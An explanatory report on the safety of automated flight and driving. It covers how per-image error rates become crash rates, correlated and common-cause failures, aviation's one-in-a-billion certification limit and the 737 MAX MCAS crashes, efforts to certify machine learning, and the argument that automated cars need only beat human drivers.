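# Can a system that is right most of the time be trusted to fly aircraft or drive cars?

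## How error rates translate into accidents

Automated systems can control an aircraft or a road vehicle for part or all of a journey. Pilots have supervised autopilots on airliners for decades. Many newer cars can steer and hold their speed while the driver watches the road, and in some cities people ride in cars with no driver. These systems make mistakes, as pilots and drivers do. Engineers, regulators and ethicists disagree about how rare dangerous mistakes must be before people may rely on such a system, and about how a manufacturer could prove that its product meets that limit. To follow this disagreement, readers need to know how an error inside a machine causes an accident, and why most errors do not.

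### Accuracy and failure rate

Developers often report accuracy, the share of judgements that a system gets right. Nobody can tell from even a 99.9% accuracy whether a car is safe without also knowing what the system is judging, how many judgements it makes in an hour and what happens when one is wrong.

A camera system that classifies ten images a second and gets one in a thousand wrong would make 36 errors an hour. If every error caused a crash, the car would crash every 100 seconds on average. American drivers spent an average of 60.4 minutes a day driving in 2024, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025), a US research charity. At that rate, the system would make about 13,000 errors a year for each driver.

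Almost all of these errors are harmless. The next image arrives a tenth of a second later, when a car at 30 miles per hour has moved less than a metre and a half. Radar may have detected the object that the camera missed, and the car may still have room to brake. Many errors also involve things that don't affect the drive. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, considered a sensor that identifies an object correctly in 59 frames out of 60, and argued that an error should count as a failure only if it could lead to a crash. Missing an object 50 metres off the side of the road would not count. Weast wrote for Intel, which had a commercial interest in a lenient definition, and somebody still has to decide which errors are relevant. But the distinction is sound, and safety engineers make it routinely.

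Their measure is the failure rate: the expected number of failures of a stated severity per hour or per mile. Severity means how bad the consequences are, from a needless jolt of the brakes to several deaths. A rough formula connects the two ends of the process:

fatal crashes per hour = hazards per hour × chance of missing the hazard × chance that nothing else prevents the collision × chance that the collision kills someone

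"Missing the hazard" here means missing it for long enough to matter. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of how hardware faults affect object detection, sets a threshold for this, treating an error as persistent when the same spot in the picture is wrong in at least 10 of 15 consecutive frames, or half a second of video at 30 frames a second.

### Why error probabilities do not simply multiply

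An error rate of one in a thousand would make long lapses extremely rare if each image were an independent trial. Suppose a crash becomes possible when the system misreads five images in a row, which takes half a second at ten images a second. With independent errors, the chance of five in a row would be (1/1,000)⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, and such a lapse would happen about once in 28 billion hours of driving. US drivers spent 96 billion hours on the road in 2024, by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's estimate, so the whole country would see three or four such lapses a year.

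Errors can also cluster without changing the 99.9% accuracy. If the image after a wrong one is wrong half the time, the 36 errors an hour come in 18 bursts, and one burst in sixteen lasts for five images or more. Every car then has a half-second lapse about once an hour.

Real errors cluster, because whatever caused an error in one image (low sun, an unusual vehicle, a person half behind a van) is usually still there in the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) rejects the usual assumption that detections are independent, because detections at nearby moments are highly correlated.

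The same problem arises with redundancy, the use of several components for one job so that the failure of one does not disable the whole. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, set out the methods that BMW used to assess its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In a simplified example of theirs, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and it brakes for a pedestrian when at least two of the three detect one. Over 1,000 encounters the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice. Since a sensor with no recorded misses could still miss one tomorrow, the method estimates the three miss probabilities as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The car fails to brake when two or more sensors miss:

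p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

To support the same figure by testing the whole car, BMW would need about 100,000 stops without a failure. A good design thus cuts the testing needed by a factor of a hundred if the sensors fail independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. Suppose instead that in one encounter out of 10,000, heavy spray hides the pedestrian from two sensors at once. Spray alone would then cause nine times as many failures as the formula predicts, and making each sensor more reliable in dry weather would not reduce them.

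In a common-cause failure, one fault or blind spot defeats several safeguards, or many vehicles, in the same way. How much this matters for cars is disputed. Weast multiplied the failure rates of a camera channel and a separate radar-and-lidar channel as if they failed independently. If each were only as good as a human driver, with two failures in 100,000 hours, both would fail together about four times in 10 billion hours, which he described as 50,000 times better than a human. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defends the assumption of independence on the grounds that bad weather impairs a camera but not a radar, while stray metal objects can confuse a radar but not a camera. Fog and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but they tend to make a camera miss real objects and a lidar report objects that are not there.

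That defence is reasonable for weather but weak for software and calibration faults. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), independence holds fairly well when, for example, direct sun blinds a camera and the radar keeps working. It breaks down when a software fault delays or corrupts the data before the car combines them, or when a calibration fault shifts the sensors' positions relative to one another while each still appears healthy. Adding a second neural network to check the first doesn't solve the problem either. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested networks on simple classification tasks and found correlations close to 0.60 even between the most diverse of them. If two networks each failed once in a thousand cases and their failures had that correlation, they would fail together about 600 times in a million, compared with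 once for independent networks.

The stages of driving also depend on one another. A car that detects a cyclist late has less time to choose well, so when an earlier factor in the formula above gets worse, the later ones do too. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models this dependence. In some of its experiments, the decision-making software fails one time in 1,000 after a perception failure, compared with one in 100,000 or one in a million after a correct and timely detection. Because perception failures are rare in the model, most of the remaining risk comes from poor decisions about hazards the car detected correctly and on time, and better cameras alone would not remove that risk.

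A software fault is present in every car that runs the same version, whereas one driver's misjudgement does not spread to other cars. Even without such a fault, small accident rates add up across a fleet. Weast pointed out that a million cars, each with one accident in a million hours, would together have one accident every hour.

### Driver assistance, driverless cars and operating conditions

The consequences of a failure depend heavily on whether a person is ready to correct it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a person must supervise it at all times. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all the driving within stated conditions, without a person watching the road. A Level 3 system may still ask the person to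 take over. A Level 4 car, which most people would call driverless, needs no human driver within its stated conditions, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere.

Engineers can tolerate a higher failure rate when a driver can correct the system's errors. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping aid. A simple limiter prevents steering movements too violent for any driver to correct, and the driver can handle gentle drifts, so one failure to keep the lane in every 1,000 hours might be acceptable. A manufacturer can demonstrate that rate on a test fleet. Without a driver as fallback, the same drift could end in a collision, so the sensors and software have to prevent it.

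A failure rate also applies only to the roads, places, speeds and weather for which the makers designed the system. BMW's Level 3 system, for example, works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour, so a low failure rate there is no evidence of how it would perform on a country road at night.

### How often people crash

The usual benchmark for automated driving is the safety record of human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the official US figures. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts deaths on US roads in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. The agency's newest figure, from *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026), is 1.02 for January to June, but the rate is usually lower in the first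 half of the year than in the second.

Aviation rates are given per flight or per flight hour, so comparing them with the road rate requires converting miles to hours. At 30 miles per hour, a vehicle takes 3.3 million hours to cover 100 million miles. A rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is therefore about 3.3 deaths per 10 million hours, and a rate of 1.2, close to the 2024 level, is about 4. The assumed speed is realistic, since drivers in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's survey covered 31.1 miles in an hour of driving a day. At 60 miles per hour, the same rate per mile would give twice as many deaths per hour.

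Deaths are only one measure of road accidents, since one crash can kill several people and most crashes kill nobody. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives the totals in the table below. The rates are those totals divided by the 3,294 billion miles vehicles travelled in 2024.

| US roads, 2024 | Number | Per 100 million miles | At 30 mph, one in every |
|---|---|---|---|
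| Deaths | 39,254 | 1.19 | 2.8 million hours |
| Fatal crashes | 36,297 | 1.10 | 3.0 million hours |
| Injury crashes | 1,676,700 | 51 | 65,000 hours |
| All crashes in police reports | 6,180,241 | 188 | 18,000 hours |

An automated car could thus look safer or more dangerous than human drivers just because someone compared its injury crashes with human fatal crashes. Definitions also affect the figures within each row. NHTSA counts deaths within 30 days of a crash, while the National Safety Council, a US non-profit, counts deaths within a year and puts the 2024 total at 42,789. The Council also includes crashes not reported to the police, and its estimate of 13.1 million crashes is more than double the official total. Death rates also vary by place, which is why studies of robotaxis use local human benchmarks. In 2025, according to NHTSA, the rate ranged from 0.47 deaths per 100 million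 miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico.

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported in July 2026 that scheduled flights had four fatal accidents in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures, down from 0.27 the year before. The airline trade association IATA (2026) includes more kinds of commercial flight, and it counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Its average for 2021–2025 was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. With so few accidents, the classification of a single crash can change a year's record. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) leaves the crash of Air India Flight 171, which accounted for most of the year's airline deaths, out of its 2025 list because the group that classifies accidents had marked the cause as unknown or undetermined.

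Boeing reports 78.3 million flight hours over 33.1 million departures, so the average jet flight lasts about 2.4 hours. At that length, ICAO's rate for 2025 and IATA's five-year average work out to between 5 and 8 fatal accidents per 100 million flight hours. Fatal road crashes are four to seven times as frequent, at 33 per 100 million hours.

Flying has a higher death rate than driving if one counts deaths per hour that a vehicle is moving, because an airliner can carry hundreds of people. The 387 airline deaths that ICAO recorded in 2025 are equivalent to about 4 per million flight hours, more than ten times the road figure. For the individual traveller, flying is still safer. ICAO reports 78 deaths per billion passengers carried, or roughly 3 per 100 million hours on board. The number of people on each aircraft partly explains why aviation sets its limits per aircraft and sets them so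 low.

### Five views on how safe is safe enough

Aviation regulators require any failure that would kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, to be extremely improbable, meaning about one in a billion per flight hour. For cars, some argue that an automated system is good enough once it does less harm than the average human driver. Others say it must be several times safer than people before the public should have to share the road with it. Some critics object to relying on averages and argue that a low crash rate does not excuse a failure that a competent driver would have avoided. Many manufacturers and regulators accept a system that makes frequent mistakes as long as an attentive human supervises it and can correct them in time.

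## Aviation's view: catastrophic failures must be extremely improbable

Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer must work out how each system could fail, what each failure would do to the aircraft and how likely that is. To certify the airliner, regulators require the worst outcomes to be so improbable that nobody expects them to happen while that type of aircraft is in service. They do not ask whether its autopilot flies better than the average pilot. On this view, people can rely on automation because of its design, which a good safety record can confirm but not replace.

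The main argument for this view is that a record covers only what has already happened. An autopilot may fly for a million hours without an accident because the one sensor it depends on has never failed. That record doesn't show what the autopilot will do when the sensor does fail, but an engineer with the wiring diagram could find out before the first flight. Nor could any test programme fly long enough to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. When the manufacturer changes the software, part of the record stops being relevant, but engineers can repeat the analysis for the changed parts. Every aircraft of a type also shares its design faults, so a regulator who relied on the record to expose one would be waiting for a crash while the rest of the fleet flew with the same fault.

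### Severity and allowed probability

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how manufacturers of large aeroplanes can comply with section 25.1309, the FAA's main rule on aircraft systems. The circular is guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another method. It centres on a scale that links the severity of a failure condition to the probability the FAA will accept. A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, whatever combination of faults and errors caused it.

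| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people | Term for allowed probability | Average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Discomfort; slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins | Distress, possibly injuries; significantly more work for the crew | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
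| Hazardous | Much smaller margins | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people; a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Normally the loss of the aircraft | Two or more deaths | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

Each step up in severity cuts the allowed probability by a factor of a hundred. Manufacturers do not have to calculate anything for minor conditions, and failures with no effect on safety have no limit. The limits are also approximate. For a catastrophic condition, the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the limit, because nobody knows component failure rates very precisely.

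The FAA also defines an extremely improbable condition in words, as one that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. For a modest fleet, this definition is consistent with the numerical limit. A thousand aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulate 60 million hours, so a condition at the limit has about a 6% chance of occurring. With 5,000 aircraft, the chance rises to 26%, and it would be 59% if the condition's probability were three in a billion per flight hour. The verbal definition is therefore stricter for a very successful type, and the FAA wants convincing evidence that the manufacturer has met it.

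### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators started from the accident record of the time, which they put at about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, and concluded that all such failures together should cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours. At first they set no number for individual catastrophic conditions. But adding up the probabilities of every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

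1/1,000,000 per hour × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the figure ever since. The figure was derived from the safety record of the 1960s, a rough estimate that aircraft systems caused a tenth of accidents, and an assumption, made to keep the work manageable, that an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions. Nobody asked the public to accept that level of risk. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, the risk from its systems would be three times what was intended.

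In practice, aircraft do much better than the budget. It allows 10 severe accidents per 100 million flight hours from system failures alone, compared with 5 to 8 fatal airline accidents from all causes in recent years.

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to a single failure condition, not to aviation's overall accident rate, and this matters when comparing aircraft with cars. The rate of fatal crashes on US roads, 33 per 100 million hours, is 330 times the limit for a single failure condition but only about three times the budget for all system failures on an aircraft.

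### No single failure may be catastrophic

Section 25.1309 also forbids any catastrophic condition that results from a single failure, however unlikely, so manufacturers cannot comply by calculation alone. Under this approach, called fail-safe design, engineers must assume that any one component or connection will fail on any given flight, and design the aircraft so that the failure is not catastrophic. A valve with a proven failure rate of one in 10 billion hours would still need a backup if its failure alone could bring the aircraft down.

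The FAA defines a single failure as any failure or set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If two computers lose power together because they share a supply, that counts as a single failure. Common-cause failures therefore fall under the strictest rule in the system. The FAA's examples of common causes include fire, leaking fluids, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance. To find them, engineers examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. They also study outside events such as bird strikes, burst tyres and lightning, and look for errors in specification or manufacture that could affect supposedly separate parts.

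The rule has exceptions. Manufacturers may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, but they cannot use a probability to justify this. Other regulations cover a few dangers that designers cannot fully eliminate, such as an engine rotor bursting through its casing.

With single failures ruled out, the calculation concerns combinations. The FAA's simplest example has two faults, one of them latent, which means that no monitor or crew member notices it when it occurs. A backup valve might stick, for instance, and nobody would know until the main valve failed. Suppose the backup is in this state for 1/1,000 of the time and the main valve fails once in a million flight hours:

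1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 per hour = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour

If the main valve instead failed once in 100,000 hours, the hidden fault could be present for only 1/10,000 of the time.

More frequent checks shorten the time a hidden fault can last. The FAA accepts the 1/1,000 limit as met if the part's failure rate multiplied by the time the fault can go unnoticed is no more than 1/1,000. A backup valve that sticks once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 flight hours. Manufacturers may rely on such checks only after showing that they have no practical way to eliminate the hidden fault, such as adding a monitor.

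As with a car's sensors, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the faults are independent. If some failures of the main valve also jammed the backup, the FAA would treat the pair as a forbidden single failure.

### What the calculation leaves out

The FAA states that its probabilities are not accident-rate goals or expectations. They help engineers assess failures that statistics can describe, such as a pump wearing out. A design that is calculated to meet the one-in-a-billion limit still does not comply if experience indicates the failure can happen.

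The calculation does not include a probability of human error, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify how often crews or mechanics make mistakes. Where a safety analysis relies on the crew to deal with a failure, pilots and human-factors specialists judge whether the crew would recognise the problem and respond in time, using simulator tests if necessary. If they conclude that the crew would do so without excessive workload or exceptional skill, the analysis may assume that the response succeeds, in effect giving it a success probability of 1.

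Software does not fit the calculation either, because it doesn't wear out. A mistake in the code takes effect every time the inputs that trigger it arrive. For simple systems, engineers can test every possible state, but complex systems have far too many. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned and documented work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The more severe the possible consequences, the more rigorous this work must be.

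The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C. It assigns level A to software whose malfunction could have catastrophic consequences, level B if they could be hazardous, level C if major and level D if minor. Developers must meet 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. At level A they trace requirements through the design to individual pieces of code, and measure in detail whether their tests have exercised the program's logic. Nobody converts this work into a failure rate, so a calculated failure probability of one in a billion for a flight-control system covers only its hardware. Regulators trust the software because of how its developers worked.

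This is a serious gap in the case for trusting automation on the basis of its design, because errors in software and requirements are what people fear in a highly automated aircraft. The FAA keeps the method because safety in service has remained acceptable. This is sensible, but it relies on the average record, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Automatic landing

The method has nevertheless allowed airlines to trust automation at one of the most dangerous moments of a flight. In thick fog, suitably equipped airliners land themselves by following radio beams from the runway. European rules permit this when pilots can see only 75 metres along the runway, a distance an airliner covers in about one second at touchdown. If the autopilot failed just above the ground, the pilots would have little chance of completing the landing by sight.

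For landings in the lowest visibility, manufacturers therefore make the system fail-operational: after any single failure late in the approach, the remaining equipment completes the landing. Several autopilot channels calculate the same commands from separate radio receivers and altimeters, and the system disconnects any channel whose commands differ from the others'. If a channel fails early in the approach, the crew can break off and climb away. Below a set height, usually 200 feet or less (about 15 seconds from touchdown), the aircraft continues on the remaining channels.

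The FAA also prevents manufacturers from understating the risk. They must normally set the probability of low-visibility conditions at 1, even though most landings take place in clear weather. They also may not average a danger that exists only during landing over the whole flight, which would make a fault in the landing system look ten times rarer on a ten-hour flight.

Even a landing system with no faults could miss the runway in a gust. The FAA's criteria for landing in fog allow a touchdown less than 200 feet past the start of the runway only about once in a million landings. Nobody can fly enough test landings to show that a system meets this limit, so manufacturers simulate very large numbers of landings in varied winds and check the simulation against a smaller set of real ones. Airlines have used automatic landing since June 1965, when a British European Airways Trident made the first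 automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight, at London Heathrow.

Emergency autoland takes over the whole flight when the pilot cannot continue. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved on a light aircraft in 2020, chooses an airport by weather, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its planned landing by radio, lands, and shuts down the engine. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically.

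It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure on a flight from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers on board. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were still able to fly, but they chose to leave the system in control.

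One success is little evidence of how often the system would fail. An emergency system can be much less reliable than an ordinary autopilot, however, because its failure kills people only if an emergency has already occurred. Under the FAA's circular for large aircraft, the reliability required of a protective system likewise depends partly on how often people need the protection. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft's only pilot became incapacitated once in 10 million hours. If the emergency system failed in one landing out of a hundred, an incapacitation followed by a failed landing would occur once in a billion hours. The designers would also have to make sure that the system rarely took control from a healthy pilot who did not want it to.

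### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the strongest evidence against this view, because regulators had certified a design in which one faulty sensor could lead to a crash. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had added a software function called MCAS to the aircraft's flight controls. When the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots corrected it with the switches on their control columns, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed again. This happened more than 20 times before they lost control.

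The rule against catastrophic single failures did not stop the design because Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. A single failure may cause a major condition, provided the condition occurs no more than about once per 100,000 flight hours. Roughly 400 MAX aircraft were in service when regulators grounded the type in March 2019. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet could have had 12 unintended activations a year and still met the limit.

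Boeing's rating in turn depended on pilots recognising that the tail was moving by itself and stopping it with an existing procedure. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had checked this in a simulator by moving the tail without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about unreliable speed and altitude readings. The pilots had to find the cause among several alarms, and before the first crash their manuals did not explain MCAS. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an activation in a simulator in 2012, compared with the assumed four, and had considered the outcome catastrophic.

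Three airline crews are known to have faced the fault. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft on the evening before the crash, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moves the tail and reached Jakarta safely. The next day's crew did not find that solution. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the motor, but they could not raise the nose with the manual wheel and switched the motor on again. Boeing had assumed in its analysis that the crew's response would always work, but it failed in two of these three cases.

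Supporters of aviation's approach can fairly reply that Boeing applied it badly. If the company had rated the failure as catastrophic, it could not have justified using only one sensor, however reliable. Boeing's repair is a clear example of fail-safe design. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if they clearly disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

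The reply is right about the sensor, but it doesn't remove the weakness. Somebody has to judge how severe a failure would be before it has happened, and every later calculation depends on that judgement. The people who make it often work for the manufacturer. In this case, the accident record revealed an error that the design analysis had missed.

In December 2020 the US Congress ordered changes to aircraft certification, and the FAA wrote its 2024 circular partly to carry out an instruction about documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. Manufacturers should now consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and should not rely on pilots' actions in place of proper system design. But an expected pilot response can still lower a failure's severity rating, and manufacturers do not have to estimate how often pilots will fail to respond correctly.

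### Why machine learning fits the method badly

A conventional autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote. A machine-learning program instead learns how to produce the right answers from a large set of examples. The most common kind, a neural network, stores what it has learned as numerical weights, often millions of them. Neural networks can do things that nobody knows how to write rules for, such as recognising a runway in a camera image, but development assurance was designed for written rules.

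*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes where the usual certification process fails for machine learning. All three work for aerospace manufacturers that want to certify such systems. Developers of conventional software start from written requirements and trace each one to the code that implements it. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, and no one can identify a requirement by reading the network's weights.

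Testing neural networks poses a similar difficulty. With ordinary code, engineers measure how much of the program their tests have exercised, because an untested branch may contain an error. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the network will handle the next one.

The probability calculation does not work well for networks either. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails per hour because pumps wear out in similar ways on many aircraft. A network's failures depend on its inputs. It might fail every time it encounters a wet runway in low sun, so its failure rate would depend on the airport and the season. Even differently designed networks tend to fail on the same inputs, so an engineer cannot add a second network and multiply two modest failure rates to reach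 one in a billion.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) listed several of these problems as challenges in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, including new sources of uncertainty, unintended behaviour and the limits of human understanding of complex models.

Manufacturers can still use a network where its mistakes would do little harm. Collins Aerospace, which employs Cofer, developed a tool that recommends an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed far more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the software falls under level D. Collins described to the FAA the conditions in which the network would operate, its training data and its test results, and they agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA did not lower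 the required assurance level just because the network was only one component of a larger program.

### What EASA and the FAA propose

The FAA deals with machine learning one application at a time and intends to develop broader standards from that experience. It starts with non-critical functions and with models that stop learning before they enter service. EASA has preferred to write general guidance first. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its initial position as not accepting machine learning in level A or B components, where an error could have hazardous or catastrophic effects.

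EASA proposes replacing the tracing of requirements to code with learning assurance, which requires developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Much of the evidence concerns data. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training examples represent those conditions, and test the finished model on separate examples. They must also put a measurable limit on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs, and show that it behaves the same way after engineers transfer it to the aircraft's computer. This is a reasonable way to find gaps in a network's training, but it does not come close to demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion, which helps to explain why EASA kept the most critical functions off limits.

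On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The agency wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act and expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), it also leaves room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas, and a second proposal was to follow in 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

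EASA then extended its technical guidance in a draft concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026. Earlier versions dealt with AI that assists people or works under their supervision. The new draft also explores what EASA (2026) calls advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, in which a system draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August. The paper is not binding, and the inclusion of a technique does not mean EASA is ready to approve an aircraft that uses it. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) insisted that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

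Both agencies are also helping to draft an international standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the working group could not agree on guidance for A and B. The group had planned to publish it in mid-2026, but ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the planned date as the end of the year in workshop slides from June.

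Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set and meet requirements for measurable properties, such as the model's expected error and how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input. For all but the simplest conventional software, the FAA has long accepted a rigorous development process because exhaustive testing is impossible. It trusts that process less for machine learning, so it has to rely more on evidence about performance.

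The two agencies have since agreed to coordinate more closely. They will hold regular leadership reviews to track certification and flight-deck automation, Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*. In September, as companies demonstrated AI cockpit systems at an event in Cologne, EASA was moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

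A proposal in the June draft would allow certification to take account of the accidents that a new system might prevent. Traditionally, manufacturers get no credit for these, because the analysis considers only what happens when the system fails. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft's opening chapters, describes the proposal as recognising a "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably made operations safer overall, a dedicated EASA board could lower its required assurance level by one step, and its developers would have to meet less rigorous standards. The reasoning is that delaying a useful system can also lead to deaths. The concession would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions.

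## The view that beating the average human driver is enough

EASA's proposed concession is based on the idea that delay can also cause deaths. On the road, the same idea leads to a far more permissive standard. NHTSA estimates that about 100 people a day died on US roads in 2025. If an automated driving system would cause fewer deaths than human drivers over the same miles, keeping it off the road means more people die. On this view, because a driverless car replaces human driving, it only has to do less harm than the average human driver, even if it does not meet aviation's limits.

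Supporters add that the public can identify the people driverless cars kill, whose deaths make the news, but not the people they save. In *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, de Rugy (2026) points out that nobody will ever learn who got home because a driverless car was on the road that day.

Airbags are the usual precedent for accepting a technology that kills some people but saves many more. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite estimates that inflating airbags had killed 320 people by the start of 2009, and that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 American lives between 1975 and 2017. That is roughly 160 lives saved for each one lost, although the two counts cover different periods. Scanlon and colleagues work for Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless cars, but the precedent is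 fair. Even after airbags were accepted, engineers went on to redesign those that endangered some passengers.

### Positive risk balance

A positive risk balance means that automated driving causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Germany adopted the idea early, in the 20 rules of its Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The commission wrote that the state cannot justify licensing automated systems unless they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". It added that if the balance is clearly positive, technically unavoidable risks are no reason to keep the systems off the road.

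The commission treated a positive balance as necessary for a licence but did not call it sufficient. It also wanted official monitoring and expected manufacturers to keep improving cars they had already sold. It said only that introducing the technology "may be" ethically mandated, and it doubted that governments could justify forcing people to use automated cars on safety grounds alone. A list of key findings published by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, makes the stronger claim that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers.

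Another of the commission's rules forbids offsetting victims against one another. A positive balance might seem to break this rule, because some people will die in crashes that a human driver would have avoided, while a larger number survive. The commission's comparison with compulsory vaccination suggests an answer, since vaccination harms a few people but lowers the risk for everyone, and nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed. The commission used the comparison to defend software that minimises casualties, provided it reduces the risk to every road user equally. The same reasoning supports releasing a car that makes everyone safer, but not one that protects its passengers and endangers cyclists, even if total deaths fall. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) raises this possibility as an objection to the argument from lives saved.

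### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, tried to estimate the number of lives at stake in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy that lets consumers buy automated cars just 10% safer than the average human driver with stricter policies that delay sales until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that users of their model must supply the assumptions. Users choose how fast traffic would grow without automated cars, how much safer ordinary cars will become, and how quickly and widely automated cars will spread. They also choose whether automated cars make people travel more, how safe those cars are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model then calculates how many people would die each year if these assumptions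 were correct.

Kalra and Groves compared the policies across 500 possible futures. Over 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all of them, probably thousands more, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years, waiting never saved more lives than early release. The totals were similar in the futures most favorable to waiting, but in the least favorable, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

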